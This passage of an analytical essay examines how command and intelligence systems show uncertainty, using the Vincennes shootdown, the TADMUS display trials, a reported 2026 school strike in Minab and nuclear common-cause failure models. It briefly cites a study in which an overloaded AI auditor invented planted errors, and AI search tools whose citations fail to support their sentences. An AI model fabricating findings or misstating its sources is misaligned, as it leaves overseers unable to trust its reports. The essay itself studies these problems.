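Another category, "unknown", usually means that somebody evaluated the track and couldn't identify it. Some of these distinctions are harder to see on the screen. In the Army manual, unknown and pending are both yellow, so a contact that nobody has evaluated has the same colour as one that somebody evaluated and couldn't identify. Friend and assumed friend are both blue. The manual's list of frame categories leaves out "suspect".

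These labels can show doubt about one identity but not a choice between two. The code that tells a computer which symbol to draw has a single field for identity, so it can't record "airliner or fighter". Position is similarly limited. One frame style covers anticipated, planned and suspected positions, so the frame doesn't distinguish a plan from a suspicion. The 2014 edition lists an "area of uncertainty", so a system can probably draw a region around a doubtful position. But a unit that may be in either of two forests needs two symbols, and their frames don't show that they stand for the same unit.

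The frame also doesn't show the force's purpose, which is the only thing in question in the border case. The code has a marker for a dummy force, but anyone who applies it is asserting that the force is a dummy. The only other place to show the ambiguity is the optional text beside the symbol. A staff officer could type "possible attack" there, but a reader might miss it.

### The Vincennes and Flight 655

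On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. It was Iran Air Flight 655. The *Vincennes* shot it down about seven minutes after first detecting it, killing all 290 people aboard.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records how the contact's label changed. The crew first marked it "unidentified assumed hostile". Then an operator picked up a military transponder signal, possibly from an aircraft still on the ground, and the label became "F-14". The ship received that signal only once. One officer suggested the contact might be an airliner, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the new label.

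The ship's large shared screens could show a contact's type, course, speed and a label of up to 24 characters, but not its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared on small readouts at individual consoles, which showed the aircraft climbing. A crewman nevertheless reported repeatedly that it was descending towards the ship. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to the captain without checking the readout in front of him. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigation couldn't establish that they had reached that view independently.

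Medical officers who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that doesn't fit. In *The Fog of War*, a history by the US Navy's historical office, Cox (2018) points to the track numbers. The captain asked about track 4474, but the computer had by then filed the airliner under 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier, so the answer he got described the jet.

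Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways for the large screens to show whether a contact was climbing or descending. He also wanted engineers to redesign the displays to support rapid decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary promised such changes when he released the findings.

### A panel for the other reading

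The Navy also started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display the programme produced for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer who works beside the captain. Earlier analysis had found that when such officers exchanged information to assess a contact, 87% of the exchanges involved matching it to something familiar and 12% involved building a story to explain it. In simulator tests, experienced officers mixed up similar track numbers and sometimes held on to their first assessment of a contact whatever they learned later.

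The prototype divided its screen by how much time an officer had. The upper half was for quick decisions on whether to shoot, and showed the contact's speed, altitude and course over time so that nobody had to remember earlier readings. The lower half gave more detail, including a "basis for assessment" panel that listed the evidence for and against the software's assessment of a contact and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe it. Officers could also see how well the same data fitted other explanations.

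For Flight 655, the case for "threat" might have listed the airfield, the course towards the ship and the unanswered warnings. The case against would have listed the climb and the absence of fighter-radar emissions. One of the assumptions would have been that the aircraft carried a weapon that could hit a ship. Morrison and colleagues suggest using the assumptions to choose the next check, such as sending a friendly aircraft to see whether the contact is armed.

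Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that the display was meant to show reasons and leave the decision to the officer. Earlier users had said they wanted the raw data before deciding to engage, so the system supplied it on request for any contact. The panel worked from a fixed set of conclusions, such as threat and non-threat, which is adequate for an approaching aircraft. A version for the border case would need someone to think of every reason an army might gather in a forest.

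Eight expert Navy teams tried an early version in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with the new display alongside its usual systems and two without it, in varying order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions crowded with ambiguous contacts. With the new display, the teams:

- identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not late, when the important contacts may have been obvious anyway;
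- were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats;
- exchanged less basic sensor data by voice, because they could read it on the screen;
- issued about as many warnings as before.

These results support the display as a whole, but they are weak evidence that showing alternatives helps. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of the individual panels, and the officers mostly used the upper half of the screen. A clear plot of altitude over time might account for much of the gain. Officers said that "basis for assessment" helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. These are opinions, though, and the reported results don't include a rate of mistaken attacks. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues wrote in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision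 Support and Displays* (1998) that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

### Faded icons, text, ellipses and ghosts

A panel takes up space and covers one contact at a time. Designers can also draw doubt directly on the map.

| Method | What it shows well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Faded icon | That the label is doubtful | What else the contact might be |
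| Probability text | Rival explanations and their odds | Little, but the map soon fills with text |
| Uncertainty ellipse | Error around one position | Two separate positions |
| Ghost tracks | Several possible positions | Which ghosts belong together |

Fading the border force's symbol to 60% strength, to match the 60% probability that it is on exercise, would warn the commander to be careful but would not show that the other 40% includes a possible invasion. A text label can give the probability of each hypothesis. "EXER 60 BLUFF 25 ATT 15", for exercise, bluff and attack, would have fit even in the 24-character labels on the *Vincennes*.

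Ellipses can be misleading. Suppose a unit is in one of two forests 10 km apart, with a 60% chance that it is in the western one. The average position is 4 km east of that forest, in open country, and the standard deviation along the line between the forests is $10\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}$, or about 4.9 km. An ellipse built from these figures is centred where the unit certainly isn't. The correct display would have a ghost marked 60 in the western forest and another marked 40 in the eastern one.

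Ghosts can mislead readers when positions depend on each other. For the two aircraft that crossed, the display would put both labels at both positions. A reader could combine one aircraft's position under "swap" with the other's under "no swap" and conclude that both are in the same place. Linking the ghosts by colour would fix this for one pair but probably not for twenty. In the border case, a reader could also count ghosts as real vehicles.

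Experiments give some support for showing doubt, but they don't establish the best way to display it. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study of US Army intelligence analysts by Tolcott and Marvin, in which displays that made doubt about enemy positions explicit reduced confirmation bias. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reviews later studies, including one in which Dhami, Witt and De Werd compared words with visual formats for conveying uncertainty in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to the words, but their judgments were inconsistent whichever format was used. Two officers may therefore interpret the same shade of grey differently, and one officer may interpret it differently on different occasions.

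Other studies in the review looked at trust and effort. Reyes and colleagues found that the size and prominence of an uncertainty display affected both people's trust in an AI system and their confidence in their decisions. Continuous displays raised trust for 58% of the participants who had started with a negative view of AI. Higher trust isn't necessarily good, because a commander should trust a wrong picture less. More encouragingly, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that novices who saw a model's uncertainty over-relied on it less often and said they slowed down and thought more analytically. Slowing down would help a headquarters watching a border but could be dangerous on a ship under attack. Salimzadeh and colleagues found that people relied on AI more, and less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain, so people may rely on it most when the operational picture is most ambiguous.

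### One confidence rating for ministers

Ministers and senior officials mostly read reports, and a report can hide uncertainty as completely as a map can. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in a study at the Alan Turing Institute for the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mainly from government, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election using made-up results from an AI classifier.

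The officials scrutinised the AI's results much more than they would have other intelligence, and wanted sources they could interpret to back them up. They trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes. In the border example, they would probably accept an AI's count of vehicles more readily than its explanation of why the vehicles were there. That seems reasonable, although a wrong count can do as much damage as a wrong explanation. The officials knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

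Hughes and colleagues propose reducing technical detail in steps. An analyst might start with a model's error rates and the origin of its training data, turn these into separate ratings for the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then combine the two into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating informs the standard phrases for probability and confidence in the finished report. Readers who want more detail can ask for it, and the study recommends optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings.

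A single rating suits busy readers. One participant thought a report had failed if it required "any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader". But the rating doesn't show whether a model is accurate on average but erratic, or steady but often wrong. It also describes only the model, so the report would still need to name the most dangerous alternative and give its probability.

Less is known about how analysts respond to uncertainty in a model's outputs. In a 2025 paper, Dreslin and Baweja describe a plan to interview analysts at four US national laboratories and show them outputs that express uncertainty in different ways. They had not begun the interviews when they wrote it. They suggest a later experiment to compare how different formats affect trust, reliance and accuracy. Accuracy matters most, because analysts may prefer a format that doesn't help them.

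### When the second reading should appear

A second picture on demand is the least intrusive option. The commander sees the leading explanation and can press a button to see the others. This works for people who already have doubts, but the air-defence officer on the *Vincennes* had the correct altitude in front of him and saw no reason to look at it.

An alert doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion. The obvious rule is to show the second most probable explanation once it passes some threshold, such as 20%. In the border case, that would bring up the bluff and leave out the attack, which is only third. A better rule takes the stakes into account and shows explanation $i$ if

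$$p_i L_i > C,$$

where $p_i$ is its probability, $L_i$ is the loss if it is true and nobody has prepared, and $C$ is the cost of interrupting the commander and preparing. Suppose an unexpected attack would cost 100 units, an unrecognised bluff 10, and an alert 5. The attack scores 15 and appears, while the bluff scores 2.5 and doesn't.

The closest test is a medical experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, which Dreslin and Baweja describe. An AI assistant highlighted cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for the conflicting answers. Experts reviewed significantly more of the contentious cases than with an ordinary assistant. How accurately they corrected the AI's labels depended on whether its arguments were relevant, so alerts need to include relevant arguments.

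Alerts have two weaknesses on a busy map. A probability that hovers around the threshold sets off the same alert repeatedly, although the software can avoid this by switching the alert on at 15% and off only below 10%. A harder problem is that the rule depends on accurate probabilities. If the tracker has wrongly made 120 vehicles a trillion times less likely than 40, no sensible threshold will trigger an alert for the possibility of 120.

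The third option is to make an officer record an identification before seeing the machine's answer. Hughes and colleagues warn that an early AI report can anchor decision-makers, so that a prediction of imminent attack still influences them after human analysts have lowered their estimate of the risk. Recording a judgment first protects it from that influence, much as sealing the agents' first answers does in a debate. But this takes extra time, and the officer may defend a hasty first guess, so it suits a few important contacts better than every symbol on the map.

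### One picture under pressure

Many commanders would object that they need one picture. Crowe made this argument in his review of the *Vincennes* investigation. The aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of it. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, put the real time at under a minute. Crowe wrote that commanding officers "do not have the luxury of reconciling all such questions" before they act. He also thought that removing the F-14 label would have changed little, because an "unidentified assumed hostile" contact would have required the same response.

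He was right that nobody can compare two columns of evidence in 30 seconds while a ship heels over in a gunfight, but a single picture can still show doubt. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing takes no longer to read than the label "F-14". Crist, reviewing the same evidence, thought the last false report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. If so, the arrow might have been enough to change the decision. The TADMUS trial also suggests that more information needn't slow a team down, since its teams acted in time more often and had to ask each other for less information.

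The objection is much weaker in the border case, where the columns arrived on three successive nights. A headquarters with days to decide can compare a map that assumes an exercise with one that assumes an attack, each showing what should happen next if its assumption is right. The TADMUS screen similarly put the fast decision at the top and the argument underneath.

Cox recounts that on 3 July 1988, Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS *Sides* correctly concluded that Flight 655 was an airliner before the *Vincennes* fired. He was tracking it too and had heard that it was an F-14, but he saw it climbing steadily, detected no fighter's radar, and got no reaction when he pointed his missile radar at it. He didn't pass on his conclusion because he assumed that the *Vincennes*'s more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture. If the shared display had collected and shown each ship's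 own identification, the captain of the *Vincennes* might have seen "airliner" next to "F-14" before he fired.

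## Access to raw sources and human collection as a check

Commander Carlson recognised the airliner because he was watching his own radar. A headquarters can similarly bypass its fusion system by opening the original image, intercept or report behind a claim, or by sending a person to look or ask. Neither is routine, because commanders normally delegate this work to an intelligence service, as Martin describes.

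### Directive 206 and the endnote

Intelligence Community Directive 206, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence revised in 2015, already requires US analysts to cite the reporting on which their judgments depend. Existing standards also require them to describe their sources' strengths, limits and biases, according to a Cipher Brief article that argues for reforming tradecraft. Directive 203 states that the age of the information can also affect a source's quality.

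An endnote helps only readers who can open the source it cites. A commander's staff may lack the clearance or computer account to do so, and the cited report may itself be a summary. In the border case, "officer expects to return within two weeks" could have an accurate citation to a transcript that had already left out the officer's hedges.

Directive 206 also covers finished analytic products, but an answer in a chat window may influence a decision without ever becoming part of such a product. The Cipher Brief lists how to source, validate and cite AI-assisted analysis among the questions agencies have yet to settle.

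### Citations that don't support the sentence

Many AI tools now put a citation after every sentence so that readers can check it quickly, but the cited source does not always support the sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people compare the answers of four AI search engines with the pages they cited. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers that people rated as more useful tended to have worse citations.

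Those search engines are long out of date, and current tools probably do much better. But small error rates add up over a report. If each sentence has a 97% chance of being properly supported, and errors are independent, there is only a 54% chance that every sentence in a 20-sentence report is.

Even perfect citations lead only to material that the model used. Suppose a summary of the border case correctly cites the government's announcement, the tents and the intercepted call. An analyst could open every link and never come across the blood supplies. Raw-source access therefore has to include a way to search the underlying reports, preferably with a different search tool from the one that supplied the summary's sources.

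### Whether anyone opens the source

The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. The comparison is observational, and Google may show summaries more often for questions that need no further reading. People looking up everyday facts also have less reason to check than an analyst does.

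The randomised experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) is more encouraging. Its 308 participants answered factual questions with a model's help, and they relied less on its wrong answers when it provided sources. Neither study involved analysts working to a deadline.

Since voluntary checking is unreliable, a headquarters could make some of it compulsory through random audits, in which someone who didn't write the report checks a sample of its claims against the original sources. If 5% of an AI tool's claims misstate their source, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Auditors would probably do best to write down what the original shows before they read the AI's sentence.

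Random audits work well for measuring how often a tool errs, but they can easily miss a particular error. An audit of 1% of claims has a 1% chance of including the claim that matters most. A headquarters would therefore also need to deliberately choose some claims to check, such as those that rest on old images or would do the most harm if wrong.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, about an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. A Washington Post account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175 deaths. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168, more than 100 of them children under 12. Experts told Reuters (2026) that a video appears to show an American Tomahawk missile striking the area.

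The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times, a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

Within two weeks, two anonymous sources told Reuters that outdated targeting data may have been to blame. TRT World, retelling a New York Times investigation, reports that the old designation passed through the military system to US Central Command, which generated the strike coordinates. People familiar with the inquiry said officials were still trying to learn why nobody had corrected it.

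Later reports described a missed warning. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note was in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a similar account from CNN, whose sources said a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes and analysts couldn't update all the information before the strikes began. One source called it "obviously old info". The two accounts may describe the same warning, so they don't necessarily corroborate each other. "Ignored" may also be the wrong word, since it is unclear whether anyone who chose targets saw the warning.

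Reports disagree most about AI's role. The Decoder says that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes former military officials and others who blame the people who compile target lists. These sources say the base had probably been on a list the United States built up over decades. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) includes over-reliance on AI among the causes of the strike.

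These accounts could be partly compatible. People may have listed the base years earlier, and software may then have moved it towards a strike faster than anyone could recheck it. No public evidence shows whether that happened.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month.

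More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role while the investigation continued. The Pentagon assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, and lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April. Egypt Independent reports that Central Command then held on to it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that the military also delayed a related intelligence review.

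President Trump said in the summer that he hadn't read the Pentagon's report and didn't think the United States was responsible, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the findings would stay unpublished until after the November elections. Newsweek reported that they were still unpublished on 26 November. Hudson (2026) points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no rule requires an independent audit or a public account after a strike that kills so many civilians.

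### What a newer picture could have shown

Whoever or whatever selected the target, evidence of the school had been available for years. Satellite images showed the new wall, a separate entrance and sports fields on the asphalt, and the outside walls were bright blue and pink. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and a Reuters investigation, carried by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, documented its website and long online presence. Four days after the strike, Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) presented an NPR review of commercial satellite images that suggested the targeting information was outdated.

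Some of these clues would have helped a reviewer more than others. A wall and a new entrance are consistent with a school, but also with a new annexe to the base. Painted sports fields favour the school, and the website names it. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for computer-vision software to compare images if something seems odd. Without an older photograph beside the new one, they would have had little reason to ask, and it is unclear whether anyone did. Opening the original may therefore help little unless the reviewer has something to compare it with and is considering another explanation, such as "this is no longer part of the base".

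Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Iran could have invented a school to protect a naval base, but years of posts and photographs would take a lot of effort to fake. A reviewer who suspected a fake would still have had a reason to hold fire and check further.

A fresh look could therefore have exposed the error under either the human or the AI explanation. It wouldn't have helped if somebody looked and still approved the target, or if a correction was lost afterwards, as the 2019 note was. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can rule out either possibility.

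### Sending a person

Someone on the street in Minab could have reported children arriving for lessons. Human collection reaches some facts that sensors miss, and it begins with different evidence. In the border case, several kinds of human source could help:

| Source | What it could help settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol or roadside observer | Whether the forest holds 40 or 120 vehicles | Sees one place, and may be caught |
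| Military attaché | Whether the neighbour lets outsiders watch its exercise | Sees what the host allows |
| Recruited agent | What orders the force has | May lie, and is hard to contact |
| Allied service (liaison) | Anything its own agents can reach | May be using the same agent |

The patrol is particularly valuable because it doesn't use the radar, so a person counting lorries might discover that the radar count was wrong.

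Writing in the CIA's journal, Mulligan argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that intelligence gathered from human sources will become more important as AI improves. Mulligan, who recruited and ran agents as a case officer, gives three largely separate reasons. The first is competition. When AI makes good technical collection cheap for every country, the remaining advantage lies in what only people can reach, such as leaders' intentions. Mulligan compares this with horse racing, where statistical models once beat experienced bettors but now give little advantage because all serious bettors have them.

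That is an argument about getting ahead of rivals. The second reason bears more directly on checking a fused picture. Mulligan imagines a country that hides its important phone calls among ten times as many AI-generated fakes. An interception service would then record everything and learn very little, since any given call would have only a 1 in 11 chance of being real. Suppose an agent inside the government confirms 90% of the real calls and mistakenly confirms 10% of the fakes. The chance that a confirmed call is real would be

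$$\frac{1\times 0.9}{1\times 0.9+10\times 0.1}\approx 0.47.$$

The agent doesn't know what the callers said, and the interceptors don't know which calls took place, so each supplies what the other lacks.

Mulligan's third reason is that traditional methods of contact avoid electronics. If an agent leaves a memory card in a discarded paper cup, a deepfake can't come between the agent and the officer who collects it. Mulligan acknowledges that the agent may still be lying or mistaken.

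*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, asserts that "only human sources can reliably access" adversaries' intent. That seems too strong. An intercepted order can also reveal intent, and human sources can be unreliable, as Curveball was when he fabricated claims about Iraq's biological weapons. The article is presented as an account of what services ought to do, and it gives no count of how often human reports have corrected technical ones. Using human collection as a check is sound in principle, but how much it helps is unknown.

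### Lies, delays and borrowed questions

AI makes it easier for agents to lie. Mulligan describes how an agent could load a private model with names, organisation charts and past reports, and ask it for a convincing story before each meeting. Fabricators used to need an intelligence service to produce convincing photographs and documents, but anyone can now generate them. Mulligan doesn't discuss a further danger. Because a fabricator's model was trained on much the same public writing as the headquarters' model, it may invent the kind of story that the headquarters' model would rate as plausible. The human and AI channels would then appear to agree independently. Nobody seems to have tested how often this would happen.

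Human reporting is also slow, and AI surveillance may make it slower. Cameras make whole districts unsafe for secret meetings, and software can search old footage for patterns that expose an officer. An agent who can leave a message only once a week may report a three-night build-up too late. No agent could have helped the crew of the *Vincennes* in the seven minutes they had. Patrols and attachés can report faster, but few of them will be in the right place.

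The most serious objection is that AI may also influence what human collectors ask. SCSP wants AI to assist at every stage of recruiting agents. Mulligan suggests using it to vet agents, advise officers on which topics to raise, and screen "walk-ins", people who turn up offering secrets. Most walk-ins are useless, so screening would save time and protect officers. But if the screening model reflects headquarters' assumptions, it could lead officers to turn away someone whose story contradicts those assumptions.

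Human collection can become a much weaker check when the AI system writes the agents' questions. Suppose the AI's fused picture misses 20% of planned attacks, and agents who report whatever seems important to them miss 40%. If the errors are independent, both miss 8% of attacks. But suppose the AI system has concluded that a troop buildup is an exercise, and its questions lead agents to spend their meetings asking when the troops will go home. If the agents then miss 80% of the attacks missed by the fused picture, both miss 16% of all attacks. The agents would catch only a fifth of the attacks the AI missed, instead of three-fifths.

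Officers need some instructions because, as Mulligan points out, they often fail to recognise valuable technical information unless somebody has told them what to look for. A service could let AI suggest some questions and still reserve part of every meeting for open ones, such as "What has changed since we last spoke?" Mulligan wants officers to use "independent, idiosyncratic, human judgment" when they choose meeting places, so that an opponent's AI can't predict them. The same judgment would be useful when they choose questions.

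The answers also need a route that bypasses the fusion system, because a search tool can miss them, as it could miss the agent's report on blood supplies in the border case.

### Too much to read, and too few who can read it

Nobody can check every original source. Deloitte repeats an old estimate that analysing future imagery by hand could take more than eight million analysts. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that before the Iran war, planners had reams of intelligence on each target, some of it several years old, and added hundreds of locations to the target lists in the final weeks.

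The objection is weaker if the check covers only what commanders are about to act on. If it takes 15 minutes to compare old and new images of a target and search the web for its location, 1,000 targets take 250 hours, or one working day for 32 people. Fifteen minutes is a guess, and some targets would need much longer. But Albergotti describes thousands of people gathering intelligence and analysing images for target lists, so a check on this scale looks feasible. Human sources are harder to add, because recruiting a new agent can take years.

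The people who check must also know how to read an original. An analyst who has only ever edited AI summaries may not notice that an intercepted remark was a joke, or that a painted rectangle is a playground. The best evidence that relying on AI can erode such skills comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

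A loss of this kind may go unnoticed for longer in intelligence work, since a missed alternative often has no visible consequence. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms that reward speed and easily readable products can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that this pressure rarely produces an immediate error. Junior analysts are probably most at risk, because they learn by reading raw reports and having senior analysts critique their drafts. Case officers could lose skill in the same way if they always rely on software for what to ask and how to judge the answer.

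As an inexpensive precaution, every analyst could work through a few original sources each week without AI, then compare the result with the AI's account. This would give them practice and supply some of the cases for the random audit.

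## Rules and tests that keep a second channel separate

A patrol that counts lorries for itself is a separate channel, but it may not stay separate if its reports later pass through the fusion system's translation software, or if one office starts to manage both channels. A single mistake can then affect both. Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem, which they call common-cause failure, since at least the 1970s, because a reactor with four copies of a safety system can still lose all four at once.

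### The beta factor

The simplest model of common-cause failure splits a component's probability of failure, $Q$, into two parts:

$$Q = (1-\beta)Q + \beta Q.$$

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone. The second covers failures that hit every component in the group, so $\beta$ is the share of failures that come from a shared cause. The probability that all $n$ components fail is then roughly

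$$\beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^n.$$

Suppose each of two intelligence channels misses 10% of attacks, and a fifth of those misses ($\beta$ = 0.2) come from something they share, such as a wrong vehicle count. Both channels would then miss the same attack about 2.6% of the time (0.02 + 0.08²), compared with 1% if they were independent. The correlation between their errors would be about 0.18. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would lower the 2.6% only to about 2.1%, while halving $\beta$ would lower it to 1.8% with just the two channels. Removing a shared cause can therefore reduce misses more than adding a channel.

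The model is crude because it ignores cases where two components out of three fail together. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook, plant operators typically use more detailed models now, but the beta factor can still be useful where data are scarce. Data are scarce in intelligence too, so the beta factor could be useful there, but any value of $\beta$ for two intelligence channels would be a guess.

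### Six kinds of diversity

Engineers protect against common causes of failure by making a backup work differently from the main system, which they call diversity. Preckshot's 1994 guide for the regulator, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303), lists six types of diversity. The table applies them to two intelligence channels.

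| Type | Example in a reactor | What two intelligence channels might share | What would have to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue and digital circuits | Language models that draw the conclusions | One channel uses human analysts or a Bayesian network |
| Equipment | Different processors | One cloud provider | Separate computers and networks |
| Function | Control rods and boron | The question "What is this force?" | One channel asks whether the force could sustain an attack |
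| Human | Different design companies | Managers, contractors and testers | Separate people at each level |
| Signal | Pressure and neutron flux | The radar count | One channel relies on patrols or fuel deliveries |
| Software | Different algorithms and operating systems | Tracker, translator and search index | Separately built tools |

The guide also ranks differences within each type. Two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer count as more diverse than the same design from two manufacturers, and two versions of one design count least. By that standard, last year's version of a language model is a poor check on this year's. Different brand names don't guarantee different designs, since two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under their own labels, just as two intelligence products may run on the same base model.

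Diverse systems still need to be independent. Preckshot assumes that systems which depend on each other will fail together, however different they are. A separate team with little experience may avoid the main team's mistakes but make many basic ones of its own.

Very different machines can fail in the same way if they share a small part. The NRC handbook describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where the packing failed in both electric and steam-driven pumps. The different power sources did not protect against that fault. In intelligence, two channels could similarly fail together if both rely on the same outdated target database.

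The 1994 guide left open how much diversity is enough. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the US addressed that question in a successor document, NUREG/CR-7007, which rearranges the list into seven types of diversity and offers three standard combinations. The first uses different technologies, as at Britain's Sizewell plant, which has a computer-based main protection system and an analogue backup. The second uses different approaches within one technology, and the third uses different architectures. For a headquarters whose main system is a language model, the nearest equivalents might be a team of analysts working without AI, a set of hand-written warning rules, and a language model with a different architecture.

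### A faulty chip at NORAD

The US missile-warning system shows how a separate channel can work. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars detect the missile itself, so the two have to be fooled in different ways. In 1980 the system sent out false warnings, which Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and described in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

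Early on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and then more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The warning came from data that NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, had processed and passed on. Strategic Air Command also received data directly from the satellites and one type of radar, and these showed no launch. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the warning was false. A faulty chip had been changing zeros to 2s in a routine message that reported the number of missiles.

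The direct feed was available, but the duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Afterwards, the officer had to compare the two feeds first under most conditions. NORAD also installed a display that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts.

Some of this separation has lasted. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examines a partly censored US instruction from 2011. The instruction rates infrared and radar coverage separately and has sensor crews report by voice if data lines or central computers fail. However, a launch is easier to cross-check than an intention, because no sensor can directly measure whether the force in the border case is there for an exercise.

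### Planting errors and removing parts

A headquarters can test for shared weaknesses by planting false reports in an exercise. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) is a protocol for checking AI's scientific judgment. Testers establish the right answer independently, save a verified copy, and introduce one known error. They then compare reviewers told to audit the material with reviewers who weren't. In the border case, exercise staff could insert a false report that the blood supplies went to a civilian clinic.

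The number of false reports that both channels accept helps show whether their errors are independent. If each accepts 10 of 50 planted reports and their errors are independent, they should have about two in common. Eight in common would suggest a shared cause.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regularly planting anomalies and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond. It is a self-assessment guide for EU institutions and gives no results. Intelligence agencies may run similar tests in secret.

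An AI model checks documents poorly when it has too many to check. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), an overloaded model that had to find absurd statements planted in academic documents made up plausible ones. Testers therefore need to count false discoveries as well as missed errors.

Planted reports can also leak into the live system. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported that on 9 November 1979 test data accidentally entered the live missile-warning system and produced signs of a mass attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that the national security adviser was about to telephone President Carter when a warning, apparently caused by computer testing, turned out to be false. NORAD then got a test facility that was physically and electrically separate from the live system. A headquarters should likewise plant reports in a copy of its system, and keep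 a list of them so that people can remove any that leak.

A removal test switches off one source, model or tool and reruns old cases to see which judgments change. The software that traces provenance graphs can do this for sources. Preckshot describes a harsher test, in which engineers assume that every identical part fails at once and produces the most harmful credible output. This is a better test for deception or a hidden fault, because analysts will notice if the radar count disappears and look elsewhere. If the test feeds in a radar count of 40 when the true number is 120, and both channels then produce the judgment "exercise", they both depend on the radar.

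### Comparing sealed judgments and switching the system off

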